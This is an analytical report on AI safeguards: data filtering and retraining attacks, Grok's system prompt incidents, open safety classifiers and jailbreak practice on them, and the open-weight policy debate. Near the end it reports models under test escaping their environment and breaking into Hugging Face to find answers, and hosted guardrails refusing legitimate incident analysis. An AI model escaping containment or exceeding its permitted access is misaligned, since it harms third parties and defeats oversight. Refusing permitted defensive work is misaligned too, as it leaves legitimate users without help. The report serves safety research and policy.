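A modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computing per document. An AI model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A simple text search then cleared every document with fewer than two of those terms, about 92 percent of the main training set. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could review the rest and keep harmless ones, such as advice to cover your cough. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train a model.

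The team tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter deleted every document that the search had flagged, without using the classifier. That removed 8.4 percent of the main training set and 9.4 percent of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The weak filter used the classifier on the final set only, which cut deletions there to about 5 percent. Both versions deleted plenty of harmless text, because the team preferred that to missing something dangerous.

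The team trained each model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They replaced or repeated text so that the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one. They didn't try to match the best models of that size, and they stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions.

Those questions were easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple choice, scoring below the unfiltered model but above models with circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's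 internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' abilities outside biology.

The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on scientific text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as those with defences added after training. But 305 million tokens is about 0.06 percent of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues say that this isn't very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

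### Information from outside

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To measure this, the team had an AI model write 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the summary of the relevant scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Someone running a private copy could supply such material by connecting the model to a search tool.

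Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied text. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

That limits filtering most where the dangerous information is easy to find and use, and may matter less where the user needs to know what to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly by comparing a large model that has a search tool but lacks the relevant knowledge with one that has the knowledge, on complicated, realistic tasks.

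### Why ignorance outlasts refusal

An attacker can strip out a model's refusals and use the knowledge that remains, but if that knowledge was filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to supply it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downstream user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned, which is true, though the user can still teach the model that capability.

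O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on harmless encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions didn't change. TAR had failed this kind of test because the knowledge was still in the weights.

The main expense for an attacker may therefore be good training material. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. WMDP's developers, by contrast, reported spending over $200,000 on its documents and questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that suitable material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. They also say that nobody knows how good the material has to be.

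Filtering training data is unusually compatible with publication because knowing how the filter works doesn't teach the model the biology it is missing. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents the filter had removed, which would have saved an attacker much of the work of finding material to train the model on. Withholding them was sensible, but the documents aren't a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the developer couldn't replace them after a leak and an attacker could collect similar ones elsewhere.

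Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts from a small share of documents, and a model can't easily infer those facts from unrelated text. Filtering is less suited to hacking, because a model learns to code from an enormous number of ordinary programs and can use the same skill to find flaws for repair or attack. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still have a model that understands software well enough to attack it. GLM-5.3's developer also had it practise finding vulnerabilities, and no document filter can remove what a model learns that way. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and cyber defence as an open problem for filtering.

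Filtering also seems to do little about general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained on fewer toxic texts were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. They suspect that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, so it can still do both after the examples are removed. This is their interpretation of several studies, and they didn't test it directly.

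Even within science, filtering has a mixed record. Casper and colleagues report in their survey that filters aimed at narrower topics haven't given lasting protection, and that one attempt at filtering didn't work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

### Does it hold for larger models?

A larger model could in principle learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, but evidence from protein models is encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data selectively reduced performance on tasks about viruses, and the reduction was generally greater in larger models.

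Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data seems to be a less durable safeguard in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering with medical knowledge as a harmless substitute, removing individual words and phrases as well as whole documents. Larger models needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, weakened even faster as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo the best form of filtering as to undo RMU, an unlearning method.

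Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text an attacker then needed before the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression | Increase |
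|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens | 3 times |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Applying RMU to the largest filtered model after training raised the requirement by only about half. So the timing seems to matter, although the methods also differ. Suppression barely affected how well the largest model predicted general text, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did.

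A twentyfold gain is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or a few hundred scientific papers. The figures for filtering alone are also far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical articles long before it can answer expert questions. When Glarou and Jaggi tested medical questions, their largest suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one at the end of a much longer attack. Their models were small, so nobody yet knows whether the trend continues at the size of a model like GLM-5.3.

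### What a convincing test would require

People other than a defence's inventors need to attack it. In their survey, Casper and colleagues say that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that the best result they know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the inventors' own tests, and several of those inventors also helped write the survey.

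The testers also need to try more than one kind of attack. Most research has focused on retraining, but developers and users alter weights in many other ways, such as compressing a model or merging it with another. Casper and colleagues found that no testing framework covered the full range. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls for pre-release tests at the level of prompts, internal activity and weights.

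The same kind of attack can give different results depending on the training data, the settings and chance. Nobody can try every combination, and researchers don't yet know which ones they can safely skip. A developer should therefore state exactly which attackers the safeguard is meant to stop, repeat each attack several times, and report the worst result alongside the average. Qi and colleagues' findings also support retraining the model on harmless text to check whether knowledge has really been removed, and asking the same questions in more than one format.

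Casper and colleagues point out that researchers report resistance in steps, tokens, computing or effort, which makes studies hard to compare. The most useful measure for release decisions would be how much money, expertise and time an attacker needs to get a model that complies with harmful requests and answers them competently. That measure should include the work of finding suitable text and assume the attacker can use a search tool.

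In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from harmful retraining before release. Several large developers say that they filter dangerous material out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell why filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* but not in gpt-oss.

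## What has publishing safety configurations achieved?

Most leading AI companies don't publish their products' system prompts, the instructions that guide how an assistant behaves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers in November 2025 for *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Only Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disclosed the system prompts of their main assistants.

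xAI's experience is the more informative, because its chatbot went wrong several times in front of a large audience. The chatbot, Grok, has its own app and also posts replies on the social network X. Its history helps to separate three things publication might do: help outsiders detect a bad instruction, get the company to correct it, and prevent it from going live at all.

### Grok in February and May 2025

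In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI had not yet published its prompts in a public repository, but it deliberately left them unprotected so that users could see them. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as saying he was glad xAI kept its prompts open.

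The Grok case is the best example of publication working. Users read the prompt and found the instruction, and someone with the authority to remove it did so. But making the prompt public hadn't stopped one employee from changing what Grok told the public.

Users also could not tell from the prompt whether anything else had changed. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have trained the model further or adjusted its output in some other way. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

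In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball salaries or television. This time users noticed the problem from the replies. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its X bot's prompt and restored the earlier version. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, to tighten its internal checks, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

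The stricter checks were the part of that plan most likely to prevent a repeat, and xAI could have introduced them without publishing anything. Publication might help prevent incidents if a company posted each change and waited for comments before using it. xAI doesn't seem to have done this. For example, it announced prompt changes in July after it had already made them.

### What the public prompts showed in July 2025

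Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. On the evening of 8 July, GitHub showed the line as removed, according to TechYes.

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model gets the message. This was not the obvious suspect for anyone reading the repository that week. The company said the update was active for 16 hours, during which old code made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'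 and blames 'MechaHitler'* puts the start of the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. the next day.

xAI's account also quoted an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text doesn't appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. The repository therefore contained a plausible cause of the incident but not the one that xAI identified.

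The public line was already in place when the code update began, so the timing doesn't show which instruction mattered more, and the two may have worked together. xAI apparently didn't think the public line was the main problem. It kept the same wording in the separate prompt for its newer model, Grok 4, even after a round of corrections, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. Outsiders would have needed the old code, the posts it passed to Grok and a copy of the model to test xAI's explanation.

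The repository was more useful for following those corrections. xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI also said that Grok, when asked for its opinion, had searched for what Musk or xAI thought. Willison (2025) found the edits on GitHub on 15 July. In one, xAI told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. In another, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity, and it later extended that instruction.

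Outsiders could see what xAI had tried, but they still had to query Grok to find out whether it worked. According to The Decoder, xAI also intended to change the model itself so that Grok would stop looking up Musk's views, and a prompt repository wouldn't show that change.

### After the repository went quiet

xAI had promised to keep the published prompts up to date, but by the end of May 2026 nobody had changed the repository for six months, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks its activity. It's unlikely that Grok's real instructions stayed the same for that long. In April an unofficial collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, listed a prompt for Grok 4.2, which it called xAI's latest model. The newest model in the Future of Life Institute's November list of the repository's contents was Grok 4.

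That list also left out Grok's personas, such as its "doctor" and its romantic companion. 404 Media reported that outsiders could read the personas' prompts because Grok's website exposed them. One prompt was for a conspiracy theorist with wild ideas about everything.

Publishing a safety instruction can also fail to prevent harm. In January 2026, X users were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported that xAI's public safety rules prohibited sexual material involving children but included an instruction to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. The rules had last changed two months earlier, so anyone could have read that instruction before the scandal.

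Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, is suing xAI over sexualised images of her that users made with Grok. AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk’s xAI says chatbot added own fake abusive content* summarises a report that her claim draws on publicly posted instructions. Her lawyers cite one that gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) describes the system prompt as central to the case. NDTV's *UK Lawmaker Seeks Order To Stop Grok From Generating Sexualised Images* adds that Grok had an instruction not to help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes.

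xAI hadn't filed a defence by July 2026, and no court had decided whether the instructions led to the images. Asato also alleges that xAI weakened earlier safety filters, which a system prompt wouldn't reveal. Still, the published text let her lawyers make specific allegations about xAI's choices before the company had answered the claim. Other companies may see that as a reason to publish less. It can't easily explain xAI's own silence, since the repository seems to have gone quiet months before she sued.

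### What other companies expose

Anthropic's record is much less dramatic. The company logs changes to the prompts for its Claude apps, and by November 2025 the Future of Life Institute had counted three updates each for two Anthropic models. The published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. They also don't apply to the interface other businesses use to build on Claude, so a travel company using it would have to write and publish its own prompt. An open-weight model may have no single prompt to publish, because whoever hosts it can choose their own, as the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition notes.

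OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including which instructions should take priority when they conflict. If a model's answers violate it, critics can reasonably say that OpenAI has fallen short of its own standard. But the document describes intentions, so readers can't use it to find out what instructions a particular product currently receives. The Future of Life Institute found no disclosure of system prompts for OpenAI's leading models.

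Anyone can read the code of NeMo Guardrails, but each company writes the configuration that decides what the software blocks. In Red Hat's tutorial, one configuration with about 35 text patterns caught three obvious attacks but missed all four subtler ones. It also blocked four harmless messages, including a question about turning off a webcam filter. These messages were chosen to show the weakness of patterns, so they don't give a realistic error rate, but they do show why you can't tell much about a service's safety from the name of its guardrail software.

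Meta publishes the weights of Llama Guard, its family of safety classifiers, along with the categories of harm they are trained to detect. Outsiders can run the classifiers privately, but they can't tell from the download whether a given service uses them or what the service does after a message is flagged.

| Publication | What outsiders can read or run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok prompts | Instructions for several products | Personas, upstream code, training |
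| Anthropic's system prompts | Core instructions for the Claude apps | Tool descriptions, filters, training |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The behaviour the company wants | The prompts and filters in use |
| NeMo Guardrails | Software that runs the checks | Each company's rules and thresholds |
| Llama Guard | A trained classifier and its categories | How a particular service uses it |

### A public classifier with a private policy

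In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that take a written policy and a piece of content as input, then reason about whether the content breaks the policy. Because the rules are separate from the model, a company can change them without retraining it. An older kind of classifier had to be trained on examples of forbidden content, so a company that changed its rules had to collect new examples and train it again.

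A travel company could forbid its assistant from discussing refund rules by adding a sentence to the classifier's policy document. The company can keep that document on its own server even though anyone can download the classifier. Customers could still infer parts of the document from the assistant's refusals.

David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the Mila research institute, objected that publishing the models would help attackers as well as defenders and make similar safeguards easier to get around. Nolan (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* that someone with the weights can use software to try hundreds of thousands of messages. Attacks found on an open model also sometimes work on closed ones, so the release could affect companies that never use the published models.

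Keeping the policy private protects against only some of these attacks. Suppose the travel company's policy forbids sharing itineraries but omits hotel bookings. An attacker has to know or guess the policy to find that gap. But an attacker can develop a message that makes the classifier disregard any policy it is given by testing it on their own copy with an invented policy, then try it on the real service. Krueger's objection is much stronger for this second kind of attack.

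Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute replied that sharing how defences work may cause problems at first but produces stronger defences in the long run. Outside researchers might, for example, find a way to adjust the weights so that the classifier resists manipulation better. He also thought OpenAI probably considered the risk to its own products low, because it has other safeguards and teams that test them.

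Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway. His team had stumbled on a method that got past every major developer's safeguards about 95 percent of the time. He still thought it useful to give developers a tool that stops less determined people. That is a fair defence of the release, but if he is right, the classifier won't stop the attackers people worry about most. Less determined people could also get past it by copying a message that works, once a skilled attacker has posted one online.

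None of them reported a test of gpt-oss-safeguard itself. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from Uber's guardrail, which also pairs a public model with a private written policy. Attackers gained more from seeing Uber's policy than from learning which model applied it, which supports OpenAI's design. However, Uber's researchers didn't report letting the attackers practise on a private copy, the advantage Krueger had in mind.

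The filter tests by Nasr and colleagues are more worrying. Their successful automated attacks relied on a confidence score after every attempt, and someone running a downloaded classifier can usually get similar feedback. So practicing on a private copy probably helps attackers, though nobody has measured how much of that advantage carries over to a live service with a different policy.

There is less evidence that publication has improved the classifier. Mavroudis said the release seemed popular and would probably help small companies that couldn't train such a model themselves. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that anyone has found and fixed a weakness.

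John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worried instead that the whole industry might adopt OpenAI's idea of safety. Companies write their own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, so this concern applies more to how the model interprets the rules than to the rules themselves. Two companies with different rules about "offensive" content would still rely on the same model to determine what is offensive.

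### Why a published file doesn't prove what is running

A case from July 2026 shows that published material can differ greatly from what a system does. A security researcher known as Cereblab examined the network traffic of Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, which runs on the user's computer, and found that it was uploading whole code repositories, including their history, to xAI's servers. In a test with a 12-gigabyte repository, the request to the model took about 192 kilobytes, but the upload reached 5.1 gigabytes. The documentation didn't mention the uploads, and turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop them.

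The uploads stopped hours after Cereblab published the findings, although xAI hadn't released a new version. According to iXBT's *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026), xAI's servers had started sending the program a setting that turned uploads off. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reports that xAI later published the program's source code, about 844,530 lines, with the disabled upload function still in it.

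This was a privacy failure, but a guardrail can fail the same way. Someone who had read all the code could have known that the program was able to upload files, but not whether the server had switched uploads on. A public configuration could set a strict blocking threshold while the server replaces it with a looser one. This can happen without deceit, since a company may forget to update the public copy. Willison recommended that xAI update its prompt repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would prevent forgotten updates, but it would still miss anything the company left out of the process.

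Asking the assistant for its instructions isn't a reliable check either. In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok 4, for its system prompt and got a message saying the prompt couldn't be shown. Willison at first thought this was deliberate secrecy, then added that it might be a display bug. He also said that in another example Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. If it did, a model can apparently repeat the published prompt without using it.

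Signed versions would help with part of the problem. A developer can compute a fingerprint of a file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sign it with a private key. The signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. Showing that a server is using the file would also require remote attestation, in which the server's hardware measures what it loads and signs the result. The measurement has to cover everything that affects the answer. Measuring only Grok's system prompt would have missed the upstream code that xAI blamed in July 2025.

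Fingerprints can also work for rules that stay private. The travel company could publish a fingerprint each time it changed its gpt-oss-safeguard policy, first adding random text to the policy so that nobody could identify it by guessing. If a regulator later asked which policy was in force on a given day, the company would have to produce a document that matched that day's fingerprint. It couldn't substitute a better policy written afterwards, but it could have published the fingerprint of a policy it never used.

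An outside auditor with access to the servers could check for that by comparing the running files with the published ones and reading the record of changes, which matters because a bad instruction may last only a few hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a smaller step. Companies that sign it agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they intend a model to behave, which topics it should refuse and what its system prompt is. The office can ask questions that a reader on GitHub can't, but unless someone inspects the service, it also relies on a document from the company.

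Outsiders can check the model's behaviour without the company's permission by sending the same messages every day and looking for changes. Changes that affect more replies are easier to detect. The May 2025 instruction affected replies on many subjects, so users noticed it quickly. If a change affects only one in 200 ordinary requests, 100 randomly chosen test messages will miss it about 61 percent of the time. A tester who already suspects a topic can do far better by asking about it directly.

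Behavioural checks also can't identify the cause of a change. A published prompt proves little by itself, but it can help with this. When Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed different in April 2025, the prompt was supposedly unchanged, which gave people a reason to ask xAI what other controls it was using.

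## Which arguments about open-weight models carry over to guardrail files?

In July 2026, American technology companies argued in public about whether their government should restrict open-weight models. The companies treat open weights and public guardrail files differently, though much of what they said about openness and safety sounds as if it applies to both. OpenAI and Uber signed a letter defending open weights (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026), but OpenAI doesn't publish the system prompts of its leading models, and Uber keeps its assistants' allowed lists in an internal database. Anthropic publishes system prompts but declined to sign the letter.

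### The letter of July 2026

The immediate cause was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of copying American systems. The alleged method was distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. On 22 July, more than 200 startups warned the administration that restrictions could give the AI giants a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

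Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published their own letter two days later. PPC Land counted 77 signatories by 27 July, and Microsoft's list had more than 270 by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI.

Much of Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), as first published, is about economics. The signatories say that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, force developers and cloud companies to compete, and keep customers from depending on a single provider. These are serious reasons to want open models, but they have little to do with whether a safeguard works.

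The signatories make their safety argument later in the letter. They say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. If the weights are public, they argue, many researchers can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as they do with open-source software. They also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability.

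They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think prohibition is the right response. They cite no measurements for any of this, and many of them would profit from more open models. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open weights could raise chip sales for companies like Nvidia.

### Anthropic's reply

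In a response Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would miss the point, because the people who want AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

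Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and he considers it irrelevant to that fear whether the weights are public. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation. Open weights matter more to his secondary fear, that people will misuse powerful models or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He says open models may carry a higher risk there because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights.

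The tampering studies support him on guardrails. He proposes, though, mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. He does not settle whether open models will be riskier, and he mentions new training methods that might make them safer.

He agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He slightly overstates the letter's position, since its signatories wrote only that openness "may" be among the most important paths to safety. But he gives a good counterexample from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence such as a vaccination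 programme takes years even when it goes well.

So the main question is how fast defenders can act on what they learn, which varies by field. A company can sometimes repair a software flaw in minutes, but vaccinating a country takes far longer. Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions, but a test measures what a model can do. Whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on things outside the model, such as how quickly hospitals install updates. He also doesn't say what test result should stop a release. For an open-weight model, the test would at least have to include a version with its refusals removed.

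Anthropic has a commercial interest too. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that after Google and OpenAI signed, Anthropic was alone in defending a business model that all three still depend on.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it:

$$\text{marginal risk}=R_{\text{with release}}-R_{\text{without release}}.$$

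The idea shaped American policy in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported to the White House on open weights. Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the agency assessed the risks specific to open weights rather than the general risks of AI. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if library books already explain it.

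NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighed three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, but wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some future models. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that such risks are extremely difficult to quantify.

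That conclusion was about the models of 2024, and we can't assume it holds for a model that writes working exploits. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to carry out a serious cyberattack with the help of AI, and 20 succeed with the tools they already have. A weak new open model that raises the number to 22 has a marginal risk of two attacks, while a much stronger one that raises it to 80 has a marginal risk of 60. If a rival releases an equally strong model a month later, that release adds almost no risk, because the same 1,000 people already have the first one.

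The rival can therefore truthfully say that its release made little difference, even though four times as many attacks now succeed. Ten releases that each add six attacks would produce the same total, and each of the ten developers could call its own contribution small. The number of successful attacks can fall again if defenders improve, but nobody can lower it by withdrawing the models. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but judging a series of releases well also requires somebody to track the total.

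The risk an open model adds also depends on the equally capable hosted model it is compared with. It adds less if people can easily talk that model past its guardrails and get the same help.

By November 2026 some Chinese developers had become more cautious about what they released. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release, Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship model without releasing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities would reach a point where they could do real harm, and that biological abilities would soon follow. The developers may also have been preparing for new export rules, so their caution isn't clear evidence about risk.

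The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This report is better evidence of harm than a count of altered models, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, since the hackers might have carried out the same attacks with another model.

### What governments have done

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, but a year later officials were considering restrictions. By mid-October 2026 they had not imposed a general ban or put Chinese open-weight companies on the Entity List, the American export blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower mix of procurement bans, support for domestic competitors and technical defences against distillation.

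The government had moved much more abruptly against two hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The administration acted after hearing that someone had got past Fable's guardrails on cyber tasks, and it initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its guardrails (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

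No government could have done the same to an open-weight model. Downloaded copies would have gone on running.

China's proposal of 16 October takes nearly the opposite approach, as it would control the export of weights but not hosted access. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft covers models that pass technical thresholds, including 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The commerce ministry says the rules would not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. It also promises immediate clearance on filing for open-source technology, though Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

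Besides licensing, the draft would impose an outright export ban on certain AI tools that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporters already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries settle the final text. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) reports that the proposal exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release. This exemption reflects a limit that Khawam also describes. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls have to apply elsewhere.

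The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security threats. In return, the laboratories would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided each model first passes an independent risk evaluation. Like Amodei, the think tank relies on tests for which someone still has to set the passing score.

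### When guardrails blocked the defenders

On 16 July, a week before the letter, Hugging Face disclosed an incident that illustrates the letter's argument about defenders. An autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and taken credentials. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack.

The team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the real attack commands and malicious code that an investigator has to submit to analyse an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that those guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3, on its own machines, and with its help did in hours what would usually take days. The credentials in the log also never left the company's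 systems.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the guardrails had impaired defensive security. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but the complaint does not rest on that interest. SANS, a security training organisation, thought the refusals deserved more attention than the break-in. Hugging Face was more careful than some of the people who cited it. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines.

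On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its production classifiers. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

The attackers were unrestricted because their developer had switched the guardrails off, not because of open weights or a trick that fooled a filter. The episode supports the letter's claim that closed models aren't safe merely because they are closed, but it doesn't show that open ones are safer. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it would handle material that other models refused, and CAISI had found that its safeguards also allowed it to help develop exploits. We can't tell from one successful investigation how many attackers found the same model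 useful.

OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved security teams use its models for defence. Such a programme could give defenders much of what they need without releasing any weights. It has drawbacks for a team under attack, because the provider decides who qualifies and the team still has to send its evidence outside the organisation. Hugging Face was also admitted only after the attack. But the problem in this case was that a legitimate user couldn't adjust a safeguard, and publishing the model is only one way to allow that.

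### The arguments applied to a guardrail file

Suppose the travel company publishes the guardrail files for its hosted assistant, which contain the system prompt, the allowed list, the threshold and the name of the classifier, but keeps the main model on a server. The table lists the main arguments about open weights and whether each applies to those files.

| Argument about open weights | Does it carry over? | Reason |
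|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can find faults | Yes | Readers can spot bad or missing rules. They can't confirm that the live service uses the same file. |
| Attackers can learn from the release | Yes | They can study the exact wording and, if they can get the classifier, practise on a copy. |
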